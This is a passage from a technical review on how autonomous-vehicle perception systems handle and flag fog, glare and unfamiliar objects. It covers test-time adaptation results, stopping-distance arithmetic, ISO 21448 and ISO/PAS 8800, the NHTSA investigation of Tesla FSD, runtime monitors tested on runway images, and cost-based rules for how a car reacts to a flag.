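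The main test applied the same strong corruption to known and new classes. On ImageNet, with a conventional network, DART averaged an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for ODIN, the next best method. At a 5% false-alarm rate, DART missed 19% of new-class images, while ODIN missed 59%. The AUROC of ViM, which relies on statistics from the training images, fell from 87.6% on clean images to 30.3% on corrupted ones, so it usually rated the new classes as more familiar than the known ones. On CIFAR-100, however, OODD, another adaptive method, averaged 83.6%, compared with 77.7% for DART.

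#### When the detector adapts to the wrong thing

In the main test, half the images in every batch showed new classes, a far higher share than is normal on a road. When known classes made up 90% of a batch, DART's AUROC fell to 70.3% in a test on clean images. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly raised it to 96.2%, and it still reached 89.2% with 99% known classes. But a car can't ensure that its first batches contain as many unknown objects as known ones.

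The prototypes can also be swapped. In one test, the researchers corrupted images from the known classes at the strongest level and images from the new classes more mildly. DART's AUROC fell below 0.4%, so it ranked nearly every pair of known and new images in the wrong order. The check in step 5 failed because it relies on the maximum softmax probability, which was probably lower for the badly corrupted known images than for the new ones.

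According to the paper, such a difference is unlikely within one environment. Fog makes it more likely, because distant objects lose more contrast than near ones. A pedestrian 80 metres away may be much harder to recognize than a moose 15 metres away in the same frame.

Even when DART works as intended, it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. As the detector learns to treat foggy pedestrians as known, it also stops flagging the ones the classifier gets wrong.

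Methods that also adapt the classifier carry a further risk. Zhang, Feng and colleagues note that some of them train the network during use to make more confident predictions. If the network gives the moose a 50% probability of being a cyclist, this training may raise it to 80%, making the system more confident about an input it should have flagged.

### Which conflicts are logical

The proof about identical features holds for any training method, whether the features belong to a clear and a foggy scene or to a cat and a dog. A system can still both handle and flag fog, because a separate component can measure visibility from the raw image or another sensor. For a new class, the remedy is to learn features that distinguish it from known classes, which may be difficult but is possible in principle.

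The loss of accuracy from outlier training is a limitation of current methods. Better detection of new classes does not always reduce accuracy under changed appearance, since SCONE beat ordinary training on both in the same test. AugMix combined with the SHE score also improved both in *OpenOOD v1.5*. There is a trade-off between SCONE's margins, but that finding is about one method with particular networks and datasets.

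Adaptation involves both kinds of conflict. DART needs a good mix of known and new classes, a weakness that better methods might remove. But a detector that fully adjusts its definition of "normal" to the current fog can't also report that the fog is unusual, for the same reason that a detector using invariant features can't. An engineer who wants both adaptation and detection needs to also compare new inputs with a fixed record of the training conditions.

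## When a change in appearance becomes a hazard

Even if a car has a network that recognizes a pedestrian in fog and a separate sensor that reports the fog, its designers still have to decide what the car should do next, which depends on whether the fog puts anyone in danger. No label on the image can determine that, whether it is based on the object's class, the weather or the network's answer, because the danger also depends on the car's speed and who else is on the road.

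### Changed input, wrong output, hazardous behaviour and harm

Fog changes the image of a pedestrian from a car's camera, so the network receives a changed input. The network may then produce a wrong output by labelling her a cyclist or missing her altogether. If the car doesn't slow down for her, its behaviour is hazardous, and if it hits her, the result is harm.

A change in appearance can occur without a network error, an error without hazardous behavior, and hazardous behavior without a collision. In thin mist, the image changes but the network still classifies it correctly. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist is wrong, but the car still behaves correctly if it brakes for cyclists too. Driving through dense fog at full speed is hazardous even if the road turns out to be empty.

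A car can also behave hazardously when everything its network detects is correct, because the detections may come too late.

### Correct detections that come too late

Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, starts braking a time $t$ after its network detects someone, and then slows at a constant rate $a$. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it covers 15 m before the brakes act and 75 m while braking, so it needs 90 m to stop. On a clear day the network detects a pedestrian at 120 m, and the car stops with 30 m to spare.

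Fog cuts the distance at which the network detects a pedestrian to 60 m. The network still labels her correctly, but a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 15 m before it starts to brake. That leaves 45 m for braking, and the car hits her at about 19 m/s (68 km/h). With the same fog and network, a car travelling at 24 m/s (86 km/h) would stop in exactly 60 m, using 12 m to react and 48 m to brake.

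Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest the car can go and still stop within its detection distance:

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

| Detection distance | Highest speed at which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 120 m | 35 m/s (126 km/h) |
| 90 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| 60 m | 24 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 30 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 20 m | 13 m/s (46 km/h) |

Halving the detection distance from 120 m to 60 m lowers the highest safe speed by only about a third. The graded reaction is also a small disruption compared with stopping or handing over to a driver every time the car meets fog, since driving 10 km at 24 m/s instead of 30 m/s takes only 83 seconds longer.

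Error-based labels don't capture this difference. While the pedestrian is more than 60 m away, a person annotating the images can't see her either and would probably label the road empty, so the network's failure to detect her would count as correct. If the annotator knew from another sensor that she was there, the misses would count as errors, but they would also count as errors at 24 m/s, when they do no harm.

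The safe speed depends on the assumed braking rate and reaction time. Fog often comes with a wet road, and if the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it must slow to 20 m/s to be able to stop within 60 m. If a human driver brakes instead, and takes two seconds to react, a car at 30 m/s covers the whole 60 m before the brakes are applied. Even at 24 m/s, it would hit the pedestrian at about 21 m/s, and the highest safe speed is about 17 m/s.

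Whether a detection distance is long enough also depends on what is ahead. If the object at 60 m is another car moving at a steady 20 m/s, the car behind only has to slow by 10 m/s, and the gap shrinks by about 13 m while it does so. Detection at 60 m is therefore ample for ordinary traffic, though too short for a pedestrian standing in the lane.

A car braking gently, at 2 m/s², takes three seconds and 81 m to slow from 30 to 24 m/s. If it first needs 100 camera frames to confirm that it is in fog, it travels another 100 m before it starts to slow. The warning is therefore most useful while the fog is still thickening.

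A lower speed removes the hazard only if the network reliably detects the pedestrian by the time the car is 60 m away. If it never detects her, slowing down gives her more time to get out of the way and makes any collision less severe, but the car still doesn't stop.

### How ISO 21448 treats fog and glare

Carmakers have a standard for dangers of this kind, in which nothing is broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), published by the international standards organization ISO and usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by gaps in a system's specification or limits on its performance. It applies to driving automation from simple assistance to full self-driving. ISO has long covered faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug in a separate series, ISO 26262.

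A fault-free system can still be dangerous if it can't perceive its surroundings correctly or if it copes badly with varied sensor inputs and environmental conditions. ISO (2022) gives both as examples and notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning. Its vocabulary fits the pedestrian in fog as follows:

| Term in ISO 21448 | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition in the driving scenario that starts the chain | Fog on a fast road |
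| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit on technical capability | The camera and network can't detect pedestrians beyond 60 m in this fog |
| Output insufficiency | What one component delivers when the condition exposes its insufficiency | No detection while the pedestrian is between 120 m and 60 m away |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle then does | The car continues at 30 m/s |
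| Harm | The injury or damage that may follow | The car hits the pedestrian |

Fog is a triggering condition only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, however unusual it looks. The same fog can be a triggering condition for a car that keeps driving at 30 m/s and harmless for one that slows to 24 m/s. Until engineers have established that the fog can contribute to hazardous behaviour, ISO calls it a *potential* triggering condition.

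Like fog, glare can create a hazard. The ISO standard covers outside influences, including weather, and counts lighting as part of the scene. The windscreen's optical properties can matter too, since the same low sun may blind one camera but not another.

A triggering condition doesn't have to look strange. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. If the sign is ordinary, a detector that looks for unfamiliar images probably won't flag it. The example also shows that braking can itself be hazardous, so a car that brakes sharply at every trace of mist isn't necessarily safer than one that ignores it.

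Harm occurs only if the scenario includes someone who can be hurt and nobody regains control in time. The standard's aim is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what society accepts, and one way to make this concrete is to set a limit, such as one accident per given number of kilometres. To compare an AUROC or a network's accuracy in fog with such a limit, engineers also need to know how often the car encounters fog, how fast it drives there and how often someone is in its way.

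The standard's measures for reducing risk include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over control. In the example, engineers could train the network on foggy images until it detects pedestrians at 90 m, limit the car to 24 m/s, or have a driver take over. Deciding whether to handle or flag an input then means choosing among these measures, which a manufacturer can combine.

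### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 does not specify how to turn a requirement on a vehicle into a requirement on a neural network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses that step. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard exists.

The specification adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It contains a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements from that model, and guidance on data, testing and measures during operation. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so the people who specify the network start with hazards others already identified.

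In the example, the vehicle's engineers would work out that at 30 m/s the car needs to detect pedestrians at least 90 m away. The network must then do this in every kind of weather in which the car may drive at that speed. The training and test data therefore need to include pedestrians at those distances in each kind of weather, and test results have to be reported by distance and condition. After release, the manufacturer would use recordings from the road to check whether the requirement still holds, and test the network again after retraining it.

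ISO also gives guidance on classifying errors by their effect on safety, which per-image benchmarks usually ignore. At 30 m/s and 30 frames a second, the car takes 30 frames to get from 120 m to 90 m from the pedestrian. Suppose the network misses her in half of those frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all 30 would be about one in a billion, and a detection in any one of them could be enough to start braking in time. In fog the misses are strongly correlated, because the same fog obscures her in every frame. Two networks that miss the same share of frames can therefore pose very different risks.

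The specification applies to AI that performs the driving function and to AI that acts as a safety mechanism. A neural network that detects fog and signals the car to slow down would be a safety mechanism, so it would need its own requirements and evidence.

The ISO document sets no limit on how much accuracy a network may lose in fog. ISO considers AI applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for such detailed requirements. Developers instead have to argue, with evidence, that their particular system is safe enough. This is a reasonable choice for a document that covers many kinds of AI, but it leaves developers to set the threshold, as the medical proposals for flagging did.

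### The conditions a system has to handle

Whether fog is the system's responsibility depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the written conditions, such as weather, road type and speed, in which it is designed to work. The manufacturer has promised that the system will work within those conditions. Outside them, the system or a person has to respond in some other way.

The ODD does not specify which images engineers used for training. Dario and colleagues note that, in theory, some out-of-distribution inputs can lie inside the ODD and some in-distribution inputs outside it. A manufacturer might include fog in the ODD without collecting any foggy images, so the car would have to handle inputs its network had not been trained on. Another might train on foggy images to make the network more robust but still exclude fog from the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region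 inside the ODD because developers generally collect training data to represent conditions they have already specified.

Suppose a system's ODD includes thin mist and low sun but excludes dense fog. Its network may then succeed or fail on either side of the boundary:

| Case | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD and handled | The car detects a pedestrian in thin mist in time to stop | It continues normally |
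| Inside the ODD but failing | The network misses a pedestrian in front of a low sun | Another safeguard has to prevent the collision, and the manufacturer has to improve the system or narrow the ODD |
| Outside the ODD but still correct | The network recognizes a pedestrian in dense fog | The car brakes for her and also begins to leave operation |
| Outside the ODD and failing | The network misses a pedestrian in dense fog | The car leaves operation by means that don't depend on the network seeing her |

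The most worrying case for a manufacturer is a perception system that fails inside the ODD, because a component that only checks the weather against the ODD would not detect the problem. A system also fails if its output is correct but doesn't give the vehicle what it needs. In fog, for example, labeling an object correctly only once it is 60 m away is a failure if the car is allowed to drive at 30 m/s.

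Dario and colleagues accept that leaving the ODD may reduce performance without causing a safety problem. But a run of correct answers outside the ODD is weak grounds for letting a system carry on, because it reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a car drives 1,000 km without a failure in fog, which its ODD excludes. If failures were independent and equally likely on every kilometre, a system that failed once every 330 km on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing that drive without a failure. A manufacturer that wants to add fog to the ODD needs far more evidence than one such drive.

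A carefully written ODD can also account for stopping distance, because ISO includes vehicle speed and sensor capability among the conditions an ODD can specify. The ODD could allow speeds up to 30 m/s where the network can detect pedestrians at 90 m, but only 24 m/s where it can detect them at 60 m. If fog cut the detection range from 90 m to 60 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s would leave its ODD and could return by slowing to 24 m/s.

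Such a rule is hard to apply. The detection distance applies to only one version of the network, so developers must measure it again after an update. The car must also estimate that distance while driving, but when it detects nobody, the road may be empty or the network may have missed someone.

#### Who takes over when the system can't continue

Who has to respond depends on the level of driving automation. With partial automation (Level 2), the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene. At Level 3, the system watches the road and a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system itself has to reach what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces risk when the car can't complete its trip.

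Fog poses a different problem for a driverless taxi than for a driver-assistance system, because nobody in the taxi can respond to a warning. The taxi has to act on its own, and stopping at once might be the worst choice. If it stops in its lane and a car approaches from behind at 30 m/s with only 60 m of visibility, a driver who takes two seconds to react would reach the taxi before braking. Slowing down and leaving the road at a safe place would usually be better, if the taxi can still see well enough to do it.

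With a Level 2 system, the driver may not know that they are responsible for responding. A driver who switches the system on in fog, when its conditions of use exclude fog, is misusing it in ISO's terms, whether or not the car could have prevented this. A driver who falls asleep is misusing it too. Manufacturers must still consider both kinds of misuse if they are reasonably foreseeable, so writing "not for use in fog" in a manual doesn't end their responsibility.

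### Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla's FSD covers all of these links: what the cameras could see, whether the system detected when they could see less, and whether the driver learned of it in time.

When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a component meant to detect degraded camera performance. A fatal crash followed on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its crash report on 27 June 2024 and, according to NHTSA, began developing an update to the component the next day.

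NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It said at the time that a Tesla had struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash and that another involved a reported injury. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from the manufacturer. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and added six more recent incidents to examine for a possible connection.

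#### From handling to flagging

NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect it is investigating. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the defect was a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions", which could include driving badly in fog. In the letter of July 2026, NHTSA defines it as a failure to detect that performance has degraded and to warn the driver appropriately.

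The emphasis has therefore moved towards flagging. That makes sense when the driver is the fallback, since a driver who doesn't know that the cameras are working poorly has less reason to intervene. But a warning can't replace adequate detection distance. If it arrives only when a pedestrian first becomes visible at 60 m, a driver travelling at 30 m/s will still hit her.

NHTSA also defines reduced visibility by its effect on the system, as conditions that the vehicle can't clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain, darkness and some bright light may not qualify, because wipers, headlights and camera exposure adjustments can deal with them. This definition is closer to judging inputs by the model's errors than to flagging every unfamiliar image.

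#### What NHTSA wants to know about the warnings

Many of NHTSA's questions are about time. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility, to decide whether to stay engaged, and to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m during each second of this sequence.

Under the July letter, the investigation includes a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. It would still include the crash if FSD handed over control late, for example by switching off one second before impact.

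The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether anyone tested how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to intervene.

NHTSA's other questions resemble those researchers ask about OOD detectors. For two versions of the component that detects poor visibility, it requests the threshold, the numbers of correct and incorrect detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. This is the trade-off between the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, but here a false alarm may slow a car in traffic.

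#### Whose responsibility was the fog?

In its first letter, NHTSA suggested that drivers in these crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the ODD. On this account, the driver must decide whether a foggy road is suitable for FSD, and the system should at least supply the information needed to decide. That is a lot to ask of a driver when glare appears suddenly around a bend, long after they switched the system on.

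Tesla's public statements make the boundary harder to identify. NHTSA cites a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether such statements match what the system is intended to do and what it has demonstrated in testing or use.

If fog and glare are inside the ODD, a system that loses track of a vehicle in them has failed in conditions it was supposed to handle. If they are outside the ODD, drivers who use FSD in those conditions are misusing it, but public statements of this kind make the misuse easy to foresee. Tesla would have to address the risk in either case.

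#### Findings, allegations and the state of the case

The strongest evidence in the case is NHTSA's conclusion from the crash data that FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or warned too late, and that in some crashes it also failed to track a vehicle ahead.

NHTSA has not found that FSD has a safety defect. In March 2026 it said the available data "raise concerns" about both the original detection component and the updated one. It also hasn't established that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash. That would depend on the speed, the distance and the driver, and the published summaries don't give those details for each crash.

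Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is some evidence that better detection of poor visibility would help, but "affected" could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash at all. The analysis also suggests that the update would not have made a difference in the other six.

Nine crashes don't give a crash rate either. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but to calculate the risk in fog, it would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in fog. ISO 21448 treats monitoring incidents in the field as part of keeping a system safe, and a manufacturer can't monitor incidents well if it can't find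 them.

According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the engineering analysis is a required step before NHTSA can pursue a recall. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and needless braking. Answers to the questions about detection distances and which conditions the system can recognize were still due in August.

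The case still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), discussed it as a current investigation. The article reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, has improved speed control for bad weather. The article is AI-generated and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence about the software. If the report is right, Tesla has adopted a form of graded reaction, and whether the new speeds are low enough depends on the detection distances NHTSA requested in July.

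## Which monitor should react, and how

A car can detect fog directly with a visibility sensor, with a simple program that checks the camera image for lost contrast, or from unusual signals in its perception network. These warnings mean different things, so the car shouldn't respond to all of them in the same way.

### What each monitor can and can't detect

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors by the problem each is designed to detect. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers specified. An OOD monitor checks for inputs that fall within those conditions but differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the network is making a mistake.

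| Monitor | What it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Rules about position, speed, weather and so on, often checked with additional sensors | Network errors in permitted conditions, and any condition that no sensor measures |
| OOD | The input and other data about the scene, compared with the training data | Errors on inputs that look ordinary |
| Out-of-model-scope | The network's internal signals or its output | Errors that leave those signals looking normal |

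Dario and colleagues put feature-based detectors in the last row because an unusual network feature may mean that the image is unlike the training data or that the network made an error on an ordinary image. An alarm from these detectors doesn't show which happened, and the remedies differ. If the image is unusual because of fog, engineers may need to collect more foggy images, whereas an error on an ordinary image points to a fault in the network.

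A monitor that works from the raw image can also detect fog that the network's features no longer register.

The separation is much clearer for fog than for the moose. Brightness or contrast can reveal fog, but a moose on a clear day barely changes either. Dario and colleagues say that a monitor has to interpret the image to detect new content. In practice that probably means using a second neural network, which can also misread images, so its alarms would have the same two possible causes.

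### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a system that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft lands. Small errors matter in this task because, according to Valentin and colleagues, misplacing the runway's corners by more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, further trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. Under the strict rules described earlier, a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.7, and one missed runway or false box made the whole image count as an error.

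The monitors worked in series:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and to roll by no more than 10 degrees.
2. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It flagged the image if any of the four was more extreme than in nearly all of the training images.
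3. The network then looked for the runway.
4. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the logits of each predicted box with those of correct detections in training. It had grouped the training logits and enclosed each group in a box of its own, and it flagged logits that fell outside these boxes.

This order saves computing time, because the system can reject an image before running the network. It doesn't change which images the system rejects, since a flag from any one monitor is enough to reject an image.

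#### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The researchers scored the monitors with three numbers, each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. They are more informative than a detection rate alone because they also show how many errors reach the rest of the system.

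The ordinary test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
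| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

(The published error rate of 20.2% doesn't quite fit the published recall. Each image contains one runway and the network found 78.1% of them, so at least 21.9% of the images should count as errors.)

Together, the monitors stopped about half of the errors but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains.

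That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be justified, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. The gains from three independent random monitors would also nearly add up. On this test set, only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at finding errors.

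The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the specified conditions whether or not the network is right. Dario and colleagues exclude inputs outside the ODD from the model's scope, but their availability cost still counts a correct answer on such an input as a loss.

#### Fog, blur, noise and brightness

The researchers then altered all 2,212 images in five ways, at three levels of severity, and retested the OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors. Each result in the table lists the monitor's safety gain, then its availability cost.

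| Change | Severity | Network errors | OOD monitor | Out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 28.1% | 23.8% / 57.2% | 6.6% / 8.5% |
| | 2 | 45.1% | 44.6% / 53.7% | 12.8% / 9.0% |
| | 3 | 60.5% | 60.5% / 39.5% | 20.4% / 9.8% |
| Defocus blur | 1 | 24.6% | 7.3% / 26.7% | 5.5% / 8.2% |
| | 2 | 42.1% | 42.1% / 57.9% | 9.4% / 11.6% |
| | 3 | 61.6% | 61.6% / 38.4% | 13.0% / 15.4% |
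| Fog | 1 | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% |
| | 2 | 26.1% | 19.9% / 58.7% | 5.7% / 8.6% |
| | 3 | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Frosted blur | 1 | 27.2% | 5.2% / 14.4% | 4.9% / 9.2% |
| | 2 | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| | 3 | 40.7% | 28.4% / 43.3% | 8.3% / 10.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| | 2 | 60.0% | 60.0% / 40.0% | 3.7% / 14.6% |
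| | 3 | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

The OOD monitor stopped nearly every error in many of these conditions, but often by rejecting nearly every image. In five of the 15 conditions it rejected all of them. In the densest fog it rejected about 95%, although the network was still right on 71%.

The monitor also failed to detect the two milder levels of frosted blur. It rejected about 19% of those images, the same share as in the ordinary test set, while the network's error rate rose as high as 38.6%. The blur apparently did not push the four measured properties outside their usual ranges. A monitor built on a few simple properties is easy to understand, but it can only detect changes that affect those properties.

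The out-of-model-scope monitor did badly on the altered images, catching only about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor depends on the network, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. Another likely reason is that the monitor checks the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway and the network draws no box. The researchers recommend removing clearly unusual images first and using this monitor for finer decisions about the rest.

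#### The fog that the ODD monitor could not detect

The system's written ODD requires clear daylight and rules out fog and rain, but the ODD monitor checks only position and attitude because the dataset has no information about weather. Adding fog to an image doesn't change position or attitude, so the monitor would accept every foggy image.

This also affects how to read the OOD monitor's results. Its availability cost was high in the densest fog, at 66.6%. If the system was never supposed to land in fog, rejecting all of those images was right. If the manufacturer added fog to the ODD, the same rejections would become a serious loss. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such changes because the changes are rare in practice. This is reasonable for an aircraft that can use other equipment in fog, but less so for a car on a route that is often foggy.

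The experiment used one simple monitor of each kind on separate synthetic images, so better monitors could change the results a lot. Dario and colleagues consider the current availability too low for safety-critical use.

### From a flag to a reaction

In the experiment, a flag always led to the same reaction, which was to discard the prediction. Vehicles have more options:

| Reaction | What it needs | Main weakness |
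|---|---|---|
| Log the input | Storage, and engineers who review the recordings | It protects nobody at the time |
| Widen the uncertainty | Planning software that leaves more room around an uncertain position | It can't help with an object that the network missed |
| Slow down | An estimate of how far away the network can detect objects | Following traffic may be faster |
| Clean or readjust the sensor | A way to tell dirt or bad exposure from fog | It takes time and can't remove fog |
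| Rely on another sensor | A sensor that still works in these conditions and is good enough for the task | Both sensors may fail for the same reason |
| Hand over to the driver | An attentive driver and several seconds | The driver may not respond |
| Stop safely | A safe place to stop, and good enough perception to reach it | The stopped car may become a hazard |

The response should depend on which monitor raised the flag. If only the OOD monitor reacts to mist, the car has evidence that the image is unusual but no sign that the network is failing, so logging the image and slowing a little may be enough. If the out-of-model-scope monitor reacts on a clear day, a second sensor can check the network's output. If both react, there is a much stronger case for slowing at once and preparing to hand over control. If the ODD monitor raises a flag, the system should begin to stop operating even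 if the network appears to be working well.

A strictly serial design loses some of this information. If the OOD monitor rejects a foggy image before the network runs, the out-of-model-scope monitor has nothing to check. A car that has enough computing time should keep all the signals and base its reaction on all of them together.

#### Readjusting the camera

The ImageNet-ES experiments suggest that readjusting a camera can help more than using a much larger network. Baek and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B0 scored 83.8% with the best manual setting, while a version of CLIP with about 120 times as many parameters scored 79.1% under automatic exposure.

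The researchers chose the best setting by its accuracy on the test images, so these figures are an upper limit. A car would have to find a good setting without knowing the right answers. It also couldn't use one setting everywhere, because switching the room's lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points even with the camera settings unchanged. A setting that suits the network may also produce a washed-out picture, which would be a problem if a person has to use the same camera.

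### Persistence and false alarms

Cameras deliver many frames a second, so a single flagged frame should rarely trigger a strong reaction. One simple approach is to wait until the monitor has flagged several frames in a row.

Suppose a detector runs at 30 frames a second and wrongly flags 5% of clear frames, independently of one another. Five wrong flags in a row would then occur about once every 31 hours. But waiting for five flags in a row delays the reaction to real fog. If the detector flags 70% of foggy frames, it needs 17 frames on average to produce five flags in a row. At 30 m/s, the car travels about 17 m in that time.

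One false alarm every 31 hours may be acceptable if the car only slows down. If it stops, 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would make about 320 needless stops a day. Each stop risks a collision from behind, and drivers who experience many may switch the system off or learn to ignore its warnings. Stopping should therefore usually require more evidence than slowing down, unless a collision is imminent.

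In practice, false alarms also come in bursts. The shadow of a bridge may cause 15 wrong flags in a row, so waiting for five in a row before reacting would not prevent that alarm. Engineers should therefore count false-alarm episodes per hour or per kilometre instead of false frames, and measure them on continuous recordings. The runway experiment can't provide this rate because it treats every image separately.

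A car also needs a rule for returning to normal driving. If it slows when the OOD score rises above 0.5 and speeds up as soon as the score falls below 0.5, it may repeatedly slow down and speed up in patchy fog. Requiring the score to stay below 0.3 for several seconds before the car speeds up would avoid this.

### When a reaction is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability of a collision if the car carries on, $H$ the harm of that collision, $r$ the cost of the reaction and $e$ the share of the expected harm that the reaction prevents. Carrying on has an expected cost of $pH$, and reacting has an expected cost of $r + (1-e)pH$. Reacting is therefore worthwhile when

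$$p > \frac{r}{eH}$$

If there are several possible reactions, the car should choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a collision is a loss of 10,000 units. Slowing down loses 1 unit and prevents 80% of the expected harm, while stopping loses 20 units and prevents 95%. Slowing is then better than carrying on once $p$ exceeds 1 in 8,000, and stopping is better than slowing once $p$ exceeds about 1 in 79.

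Now suppose that one stretch of road in 10,000 contains a danger that would cause a collision. A monitor flags 90% of these stretches and 5% of the safe ones. The probabilities and expected costs are:

| Evidence | Probability of collision | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| One flag | 0.18% | 18.0 | 4.6 | 20.9 |
| Flags from two independent monitors | 3.1% | 313.9 | 63.8 | 35.7 |

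Slowing down is the right response to a single flag, even though more than 99% of these flags are false alarms, because slowing down unnecessarily does little harm. Stopping is worthwhile only when a second, independent monitor also flags the input. A second flag from the same monitor on the next camera frame adds little evidence, because whatever caused a false alarm in one frame is probably still there in the next.

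By the same reasoning, each additional monitor in the runway test needs its own justification. Using the out-of-model-scope monitor alone is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as discarding a correct one. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two is worthwhile only if that ratio is at least 4.7, because it discards wrong answers on another 2.3% of images and correct answers on another 10.8%.

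#### What the rule assumes

The rule needs a believable value of $p$ for the conditions where the monitor is used, but engineers have the least data on those conditions. Dang and colleagues trace research on rejection thresholds to a 1970 paper by Chow, and note that most of it assumes the data in use resemble the training data. That assumption may fail in fog. If $p$ is uncertain, engineers can compare the reactions across a plausible range of values. In the example, slowing down when there is no danger loses one unit, but carrying on when $p$ is 1% loses 79 units more on average than slowing down.

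The rule also puts injuries and delays on one scale, even though the delay affects passengers and the injury may be to a pedestrian. It treats each decision separately, so it ignores any loss of trust after repeated false alarms unless engineers include that in $r$. The values of $r$ and $e$ can also change with the weather. For example, stopping in a traffic lane is far more dangerous in dense fog than on a clear, empty road.

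Using a standard statistical score instead of explicit costs doesn't avoid these problems. Dang and colleagues initially chose thresholds by maximizing the F1 score, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every test image.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

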